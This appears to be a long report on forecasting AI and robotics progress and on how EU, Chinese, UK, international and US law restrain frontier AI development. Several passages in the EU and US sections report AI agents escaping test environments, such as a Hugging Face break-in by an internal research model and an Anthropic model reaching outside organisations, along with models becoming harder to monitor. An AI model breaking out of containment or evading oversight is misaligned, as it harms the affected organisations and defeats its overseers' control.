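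The cars have a good safety record where they operate. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (about three instead of 58). *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body of American car insurers, found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample there was small.

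Two separate analyses with similar results on injuries are fairly strong evidence, but they don't cover every kind of driving. Waymo's cars run on city roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and the five cities in the comparison get no appreciable snow. Some critics cited by Infobae think the comparison mostly shows the benefit of automatic emergency braking, since many human drivers use old cars without it. IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for other companies because they don't disclose their driverless mileage.

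Averages can also hide failures that affect many cars at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars could treat these as four-way stops, but sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm first. So many cars sent requests at the same time that the staff fell behind, and stationary taxis blocked junctions. In May 2026, Waymo took its cars off freeways because of problems around construction sites, and did not start returning them until the end of July.

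It is hard to say how much the cars depend on people. Brooks reports a belief that they need remote help every few miles. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses official California data for July to September 2026, which show 161,824 stops with remote assistance over 33.3 million miles. That is one per 206 miles, or about four per 100 rides, but the count may leave out requests that staff answered without the car having to stop. Waymo's growth in the state was also uneven. Waymo completed a record 1.53 million rides in September, but its total for the quarter was 3% lower than in the previous one.

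### Brooks's predictions

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about driverless cars, robotics and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most have the form "no earlier than" a given year. The table lists several with his 2026 assessments.

| Prediction | Date | Brooks's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| A successor to deep learning as the next big thing in AI | 2023 to 2027 | Right: large language models, in 2023 |
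| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo looks like this, but people assist the cars |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Right, scored early |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Right, scored early; no reliable demonstration of even one task |
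| A robot that carries parcels inside the front door | In use no earlier than 2028 | Right, scored early; no plausible demonstration |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Still open |

Brooks concludes that he did well and was, if anything, slightly too optimistic. His scores are less impressive than they look, because a "no earlier than" prediction can't fail when something arrives late or never arrives. The results show that he was right to doubt the executives, but not that he can predict when an invention will arrive. Predictions with a closing date are a harder test. He had expected a major city to reserve a large area for driverless cars by 2031, and now thinks this is in grave danger of not happening.

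The taxi prediction is the most doubtful case. Eight years before his earliest date, Waymo had a service that, by his own account, looked and felt like the one he described. He refuses to count it because companies had promised cars that needed no human help. That is consistent with what he meant in 2018, but a passenger or taxi driver would probably say he was eight years too cautious. His early score for 50 cities will probably hold, although Waymo has grown faster than he assumed. He expected it to reach ten cities in 2026, and Clubic already counted 15 in September.

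The first row of the table fits Popper's argument about predicting discoveries. Brooks expected something big no earlier than 2023 and thought that its key paper already existed, but he admits he had no idea it would be language models. (They also run on deep networks, so calling them a successor to deep learning is generous.)

### Humanoids and general-purpose robots

Brooks predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will still be "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, though he accepts that it may improve markedly by then. He also predicts that walking humanoids will remain unsafe close to people unless someone invents new mechanical systems. His company Rethink Robotics sold thousands of humanoids without legs, so he knows the practical problems well. But his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in doubts about its rivals.

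His evidence on humanoids is mainly what companies have failed to show. He observes that in live demonstrations of robots handling objects, a person always controls them remotely. Videos of robots working autonomously mostly show slow, simple pinch grips, and the "homes" in them resemble film sets, with wide, clear paths and nobody around. Some company leaders are cautious too. At the end of 2025, Kaan Dogrusoz of Weave Robotics compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer.

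A video of a robot doesn't show how many attempts failed or whether the robot had practised in the same room. Proper tests take a long time, as they do for self-driving cars, because it takes many attempts to show that failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 100 attempts, its developers need about 300 attempts without a failure, which takes ten hours at two minutes each. For less than one failure in 10,000, they need about 30,000 attempts and 1,000 hours. They also have to test in many different homes, because a robot that succeeds 300 times in one kitchen may still fail in another.

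A scaling law for robots, like those for language models, would help forecasters estimate how much data a useful robot needs. Researchers can fit a curve for a particular robot and set of tasks, but it may not hold for a robot with different hands. As with language models, training error can also fall steadily without a steady rise in completed tasks, because one small mistake can tip over a cup and leave the robot in a situation that no operator recorded.

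### A sudden advance or slow progress

Robotics could advance suddenly, as computer vision did. Once one robot could load any dishwasher, its maker could copy the software to every robot of the same type. A robot good enough to sell would also help close the data gap, because it would gather data during hours that customers paid for. Waymo's cars now drive 1.3 million miles in about two and a half days, a distance that took the leading developer of 2016 several years.

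Reaching that point is difficult. Waymo spent 11 years and a great deal of its parent company's money before it opened a driverless service to the public. Companies building humanoid robots hope to get there faster. According to Brooks, all their current plans for robots in customers' homes involve a remote operator. He counts this against them, but it also lets them collect data from real homes before the software is ready. Whether this works depends on how quickly the robots come to need less help, since the company has to pay the operators. If Brooks is right that the companies are recording the wrong data, the robots may go on needing almost as much help.

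Buyers also differ in how much failure they accept. An army might use a cheap attack drone that misses one time in five, so autonomous weapons could spread long before household robots do.

Even a sudden advance in the laboratory would not put robots in most homes quickly. Brooks cites the head of one humanoid robot company who expects robots in 10% of American households by 2030, which is about 13 million homes. If 10,000 homes had one at the start of 2026, the number would have to grow sixfold every year for four years. Launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew by 38% a year over eight years, which Brooks considers exceptionally fast for a complex technology. Cheap robots might spread faster than rockets, but their makers would still have to build factories, satisfy safety regulators and repair broken robots.

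## Law in Europe, China and international agreements

Because forecasts of AI development are so unreliable, lawmakers have to choose how early in a model's development a law should apply. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, tries to leave research unrestricted while regulating the largest models from an early stage.

### The research exemptions in the AI Act

The Act applies to any company, European or foreign, that places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. Several of its provisions exclude research from its scope.

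Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on an AI system or model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption applies equally to a university and to OpenAI, and to training runs of any size. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation.

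Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts systems and models that a developer builds and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Because the exemption depends on purpose rather than timing, it continues after people start using the model. A model that simulates how a fruit fly walks would probably qualify, but a general assistant that chemists happen to use would not.

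Recital 25 gives the reasons for both exemptions. Recitals are the numbered explanations before the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals cannot create duties themselves. In the version on AI Act Explorer, Recital 25 cites freedom of science and extends the pre-release exemption to research aimed at a product. It also narrows the exemption for science by keeping AI systems used as research tools subject to the Act unless their developers built them solely for science. Researchers must follow recognised ethical and professional standards, but the recital does not specify who enforces them.

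The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not restrain military laboratories at all.

The exemptions can favour secrecy because so much depends on whether a model has been released. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that academics who publish models on GitHub or Hugging Face alongside their papers may fall under the Act, despite Recital 25. Their duties would usually be light, since the Act relaxes many requirements for open-source work. Still, a doctoral student who uploads a small model could have legal duties, while a company that trains a much larger model but never releases it has none.

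### Duties that begin during training

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching $10^{25}$ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Legislators included the second condition because companies reserve chips for a large run well in advance and so can estimate its size. The cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example would pass the threshold in just under three days. Even a developer that had not foreseen this would have to notify the Commission by about day 17 of a run that might last for months. But the developer does not need the Commission's permission to keep training.

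Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce the systemic risks of such models, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. The systemic risks include those from developing a model as well as from selling and using it. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission counts a model's life from the start of its large pretraining run.

This seems to contradict Article 2(8), which exempts development. Pistillo separates the question of what a developer must do before releasing a model that the Act covers from the question of whether the Act covers a model used only inside the company. A company that plans to sell a model in the EU has to manage the model's risks during training, because it will later have to show that it did. If the company never releases the model, the same duties may never arise.

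The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, sets out in detail how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, companies that don't sign must comply in another way. Signatories agree to assess risks over a model's whole life, with lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute. They also have to check whether the model can automate AI research.

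Measure 4.2 of the Code comes closest to a limit on research. Signatories commit to proceed with a model's development, release or use only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Taken literally, this commitment could stop a training run halfway through.

How much the code of practice restrains a company depends on who decides what is acceptable, and each signatory writes its own criteria, runs or commissions the tests and judges the results. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can challenge a poor assessment, but it relies mostly on evidence the company has supplied. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders, which objects that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The letter calls for the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results.

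These duties apply during training, and a regulator can enforce the ones in the Act. They forbid work only if the developer itself judges the risks unacceptable, or if the regulator proves that the developer was wrong to accept them. They therefore restrain research more than a duty to publish a report would, but less than a licensing requirement would.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the threshold is about $10^{25}$ FLOP. A company could stay far below this and still add a dangerous ability through reinforcement learning.

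### Models that never leave the company

It is unclear whether the Act covers internal deployment because, unlike California's Senate Bill 53, it does not expressly mention internal use. The most detailed analysis so far is Pistillo's, summarised in Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025). Pistillo works at Apollo, an AI safety organisation that has campaigned for closer attention to internal deployment, but he takes the opposing arguments seriously.

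The argument that the Act covers a company's internal use of AI starts from the definition of "putting into service", which includes supplying an AI system "for own use in the Union". A company that gives its staff in Dublin a new coding agent arguably does this. Pistillo finds three other ways the Act could apply. The company may count as placing the system on the market when it makes the system available for business use, including its own. It may also be a "deployer", which has duties too, if its staff in the EU work with the system. And the Act applies when a system runs abroad but people use its output in the EU.

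On this reading, the Act would apply as follows.

| What the company does | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrains and tests a model that nobody uses yet | No | Article 2(8) |
| Gives staff in the EU an agent that helps build its next product | Yes | Own use in the Union |
| Builds a model only to study how such models work | No | Article 2(6) |
| Uses an agent only in California, with no output reaching the EU | Probably not | No link to the Union |

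The most serious objection is that the Act treats models and systems differently. Article 2 mentions putting systems into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. A company could argue that it never placed an internal model on the market. Pistillo replies that staff can't do much with a model until it has software around it, and that under Recital 97 a model counts as placed on the market once its developer has built it into a system that is in service.

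The company could also cite Recital 97, which exempts a developer's own model when it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect anyone's rights. But under the next sentence of the recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The recital as a whole therefore favours covering frontier models, but a court could decide that a recital cannot fill a gap in the articles.

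A company might also claim the exemption for scientific research, since its best internal models do research. Pistillo considers this exemption narrow. He compares it with EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as controlled experiments at laboratory scale and excludes product development. Using an agent to improve the next commercial model would not meet that definition. The Commission could still choose a broader one, perhaps one that includes research on the scale of CERN's particle experiments.

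The case for covering an agent that EU staff use every day is fairly strong, but it is much weaker for a research model that stays in the United States. Such a model has already caused trouble. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in attributed the broadest confirmed role to an "internal-only research model".

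### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Office can evaluate models before release. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

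In extreme cases, the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. These measures concern the EU market, so a company that had to withdraw a model from sale there could still use it elsewhere, including to help train a successor. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, which might require changes to work in progress. There is no example yet of such an order.

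So far, the AI Office has asked companies for information, sending its first formal requests in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One dealt with security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. A company that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine, and if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

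Some of the questions concern development more than products on sale. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the Act's scientific advisers that the requests covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The break-in at Hugging Face and a case in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing prompted this. According to Uuk, the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

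Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry said that it "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official said that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays both comments from Euronews interviews.

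The official's argument is hard to find in the text, though it sounds reasonable. Placing a model on the market and putting a system into service both mean supplying it to someone, which does not happen in an escape. The exception for real-world testing helps little, because it concerns trials that a developer runs for the system's intended purpose. Article 55 gives the Commission a stronger argument. If one of the models involved was on sale in the EU, weak containment during testing could count as a failure by OpenAI to manage the risks of developing that model. People familiar with the Commission's plans made a similar point in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. This argument is much harder to apply to a model used only internally.

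A formal case might settle some of this. Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open proceedings against both companies before the end of 2026, or in January if the decision was delayed. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The case would be a large job for a small unit, which had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The Commission also risks a dispute with the United States, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

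Even the Act's outright bans do not cover development. Since 2 December 2026, it has been illegal in the EU to sell, put into service or use an AI system that generates sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine for a company as €35 million or 7% of turnover. Under the AI Act, someone could still build such a system in a laboratory without using it.

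### China

China has regulated AI mainly through rules for particular kinds of services offered to the public. The most important for frontier models are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China.

Article 2 of the Measures excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The regulators' first draft, from April 2023, covered research and development, but the final version dropped that wording and added the exclusion. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without coming under the Measures, although separate rules require ethics review of some research.

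Launching a service is much harder. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithms with the authorities. In practice, officials decide whether a chatbot may open to the public. Under technical guidance from 2024, companies should prepare at least 2,000 test questions and reach a pass rate of at least 90%. Many of the questions concern political content, so a model could pass even if it is very good at breaking into computer networks.

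This approval requirement is a binding limit on release. It is stricter than the EU's rules, which let a developer put a model on sale without first obtaining permission. It affects training only indirectly. For example, the Measures require lawful sources of training data, so a company that hopes to launch a service has to choose its data accordingly.

The Chinese state probably has more control than the written rules give it, because it can also put pressure on companies directly. For example, it blocked Meta's purchase of a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The government could presumably stop a training run without a law written for that purpose, but it may not want to, because it is trying to catch up with the United States.

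### The United Kingdom

As of early December 2026, the UK had no statute on frontier models, although the government said in July 2024 that it would seek legislation for developers of the most powerful models. Bills to ban superintelligence have not become law.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests leading models, often before release, by agreement with the companies. It cannot demand access to a model, delay a launch or stop a training run, so its findings restrain a developer only if the developer or the public takes them seriously.

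General law still applies to AI research. Researchers who train on personal data must follow data protection law, and the regulator can order them to stop using the data. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers hacking, but its main offence requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised. This makes the offence hard to apply when an agent breaks into a company's systems while its developers believe it is still inside a test.

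### The Council of Europe convention and the United Nations

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024. Euronews described it as the first binding international AI treaty and noted that non-European countries can sign it. It enters into force after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council members.

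The convention does not cover most frontier research. Article 3 excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, and excludes national defence completely. States also do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests. For private companies, each state can either apply the convention's principles directly or take other suitable measures.

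The convention excludes research unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, an exception the AI Act lacks. An agent that escaped from a test and copied people's private messages would fit this wording fairly easily, whether or not anyone had placed it on a market.

But the convention binds governments rather than laboratories. It sets up a conference where member states review how they apply it. It creates no court that could fine a company or halt its work. States must consider whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but they may decide that none do.

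The United Nations has so far created forums for discussing AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts, which writes reports without prescribing policy, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both are limited to non-military AI, and neither can forbid anything or require a company to disclose what it is training. Virkkunen has said that the EU is pursuing a global agreement through the UN, the G7 and the G20, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report.

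### Autonomous weapons

Military research falls outside the AI Act, the convention and the UN's new bodies, but Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, does apply to it. The article requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon while the state is still studying or developing it. This duty binds the states that have joined the protocol, which include China and Russia but not the United States. However, each state carries out its own review and does not have to publish the result. The review covers whether armed forces could lawfully use the weapon, not whether the research is too dangerous to do.

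Governments have discussed an agreement on autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Since 2017 a group of government experts has met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, mainly to discuss weapons that can select and attack a target without further human intervention. Many states favour prohibiting those that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulating the rest. The group decides by consensus, so a single country can block a text. In December 2024, 166 states voted in the UN General Assembly for further talks and three voted against, including Russia, which also takes part in the Geneva group.

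The group's mandate was to work out the elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026, in time for a review conference that November. States would still have to negotiate a treaty protocol based on those elements, and it would bind only the states that ratified it. Verification would also be difficult, because the difference between a drone that needs a person's approval to fire and one that doesn't may be a software setting. An inspector might examine the drone and find nothing wrong, and the research behind both versions would be much the same.

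### The dialogue between the United States and China

An agreement between the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, could restrain frontier research more than any of these treaties, but the two countries have only started talking. In 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, which restricts one use of AI but not research on it. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Xi and Donald Trump agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said at the time that the two countries would set up a protocol, in particular to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

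On 25 September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, which is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' slightly different texts. The Chinese text uses the name China-U.S. AI Dialogue and schedules the next exchange for November, while the American text schedules it by November. Trump prefers the American name. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but did not adopt it.

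The channel could be useful if an AI agent from one country attacked systems in the other and each government had to judge quickly whether the attack was deliberate. Both governments would need to know when to use it and what to say. The Greek outlet InfoCom reported in September that the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. It is unclear whether the November exchange took place.

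Neither government accepted any limit on the models its companies may train. The two governments would use the channel only after something had gone wrong, and each would decide how much to tell the other.

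## United States law and lawsuits

Most leading frontier developers are American, so United States law could restrain their research more directly than any foreign rule or treaty. Congress has not passed a law on developing frontier models, and the White House relies on voluntary measures. Three states have passed their own laws, and nine state governments and a group of nonprofits have asked courts to forbid some kinds of development.

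### Federal orders and promises

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. An executive order instructs federal agencies and can impose duties on private companies only where a statute gives the president that power. This one imposes no duties on companies. It requires agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts set the limit at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

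The framework covers models whose hacking ability, measured by classified tests, passes a threshold set by the director of the National Security Agency. Because the tests measure the ability that worries the government, they avoid the main weakness of compute thresholds. But officials can test only the models that developers offer them, and outsiders can't check which models pass a secret threshold. The order also states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing AI models.

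President Biden had gone slightly further with a 2023 order that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to make developers report training runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP and the results of their safety tests. Developers didn't need permission to start a run. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Trump's order also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The main federal hacking statute mostly requires intentional access without authorisation, so, like the British law, it is hard to apply when an agent escapes from a test.

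The government also has power as a customer, which it has used mainly to speed up adoption. According to Mondaq, a national security memorandum of 5 June directs agencies to adopt advanced models quickly from several suppliers. It also bars suppliers from keeping the ability to disable or substantially change, without the government's approval, a system that the armed forces depend on.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its terms at length. Each company agrees to monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and to ensure that the models don't hack into systems. An internal team and then an independent auditor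 or evaluator check that these controls work, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

The accord applies during training, which makes it broader than a rule about releases. But it doesn't name an ability or a model size at which a company must stop, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

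A company that breaks such a promise could still face legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and a company that advertises safety controls it doesn't have may be deceiving its customers. On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers.

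An inquiry doesn't limit research by itself. The FTC can demand documents, and if it finds a violation it can negotiate a settlement or go to court. Some of its settlements have required companies to delete models. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had misled users about its practices, delete face-recognition models developed with their pictures. The FTC could presumably seek the same remedy against a frontier developer that had obtained training data by deception.

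The FTC would find it harder to act against a model only because it is dangerous. To prove that a practice is unfair, the agency must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. This test covers future harm, but the FTC would still have to predict that harm.

### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

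The three state laws on frontier models are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Mondaq describes them as a de facto national framework because they apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
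|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Compute threshold | $10^{26}$ FLOP | $10^{26}$ FLOP | $10^{26}$ FLOP |
| Annual revenue above which the fullest duties apply | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Main duties | Safety framework, report at release, incident reports | Much the same as California | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger |
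| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Civil penalties |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Frameworks and audits in January 2028 |
| Limit on training | None | None | None |
| Risks of internal deployment | Covered | Probably covered, as in California | Probably covered, as in California |

California's compute threshold is ten times the European one. The cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example would reach it after about 29 days. The total includes compute used for pretraining, reinforcement learning and other later modifications, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A handful of models exceed it now, but Mondaq cites a projection of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

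California's law applies to a developer once it begins a training run intended to pass the threshold. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months.

The developer must then follow the framework it has published. If it promises to pause at a certain level of ability and carries on, the attorney general can seek a penalty, so a voluntary pause becomes partly enforceable. But the developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty for a violation is also less than 1% of what it costs to develop a leading system, so a company in a close race with its rivals might decide to pay it.

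The bill that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The ban does not seem to have survived, because Mondaq's comparison lists New York's main duties as frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections, with no prohibition on release. The original ban applied to deployment, so a developer could still have finished training a model that it was not allowed to release.

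Illinois has gone furthest in checking what companies report. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company and publish a summary of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The attorney general can ask for the full report. These rules make it riskier for companies to make false reports, but an auditor who finds a dangerous model can't order the company to stop work on it.

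According to the National Law Review, Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act bans developing or deploying an AI system with certain intentions, such as encouraging people to harm themselves, or for the sole purpose of producing child pornography. The ban is binding, but it depends on the developer's intent. Developers of general-purpose models have other purposes, so it hardly affects frontier research.

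### Why most of the duties concern disclosure

In 2024, California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Before training a model, developers would have had to adopt a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. The bill would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it regulated models based on their cost and size without enough regard for how people used them. He then commissioned the California report on frontier AI policy, which recommended more transparency, and SB 53 followed.

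Disclosure also requires less foresight than a ban, because a developer can report an ability that nobody expected. If the reports show a serious danger, the legislature can pass a stricter law. This is a reasonable answer to the evidence dilemma if the danger grows slowly enough for the legislature to react.

Companies have accepted these laws much more readily than the earlier bills. OpenAI endorsed SB 315, and on the day the Illinois House passed it, the company published a governance framework designed to fit all three states' requirements. The laws add only modest work for a company that already writes safety reports, and similar duties across states suit it better than 50 different sets of rules.

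The federal government has pushed states towards lighter rules. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an order Trump signed in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. An executive order can't cancel a state law, but Congress can, and a draft House bill would block state laws on AI development for three years.

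Duties to disclose are also easier to defend under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has applied a lenient test when a state requires businesses to include factual, uncontroversial information in their advertising. But in 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social network X against a California law requiring social media companies to report how they moderate certain kinds of content.

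In April 2026, xAI sued on First Amendment grounds to stop Colorado's AI Act, which imposed general duties of care on developers and deployers. According to the National Law Review, the court granted a joint request to suspend enforcement, and in May, before any court had ruled on xAI's arguments, the state replaced the law with a narrower one on automated decisions. The governor had worried since 2024 that the original law would hamper innovation, so the lawsuit was probably only part of the reason for the change.

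### Lawsuits that seek to stop development

Several plaintiffs have turned to older consumer protection and public nuisance laws because no statute lets an American regulator stop a training run. Plaintiffs in three sets of lawsuits are asking courts for orders against AI development itself.

| Plaintiff | Court | Order sought | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | State court in Highlands County | OpenAI may not develop new models without independent safeguards and approval | Request still pending in mid-November 2026 |
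| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | One court in each state | OpenAI may not develop self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values | Filed on 14 October; no known ruling on development |
| Four nonprofits | San Francisco Superior Court | Five companies may not develop or deploy models more capable than their best current ones | Filed on 12 November; no ruling or response by the next day |

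Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. The claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence, failure to warn and public nuisance, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*. The case had moved to federal court, but *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reported in September that a federal judge had sent it back. On 28 September, Attorney General James Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided.

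Florida's attorney general wants to ban OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, misrepresenting its safety and prolonging conversations to keep people engaged, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The ban he wants on developing models without outside approval is far broader. It would work much like a research licence, except that an independent third party would give approval instead of a regulator.

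Uthmeier also points out that Altman has publicly supported slower development. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* quotes him calling this a rare request for an injunction that the defendants themselves have endorsed. The argument is clever but weak, because a company can want a rule that slows all its competitors and still oppose one that slows only itself. OpenAI replied that it wants policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". Three days before the request, it had also announced a pause in training its most capable models.

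Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported in mid-November that Florida's request was still pending. A few days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Asking a court to halt a company's work does not by itself require the company to stop.

The eight states filed separately but used the same outside lawyers, and their complaints share long passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main charge as unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The lawsuits also allege that ChatGPT encouraged violence and suicide and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa's separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents comes closest to a complaint about research.

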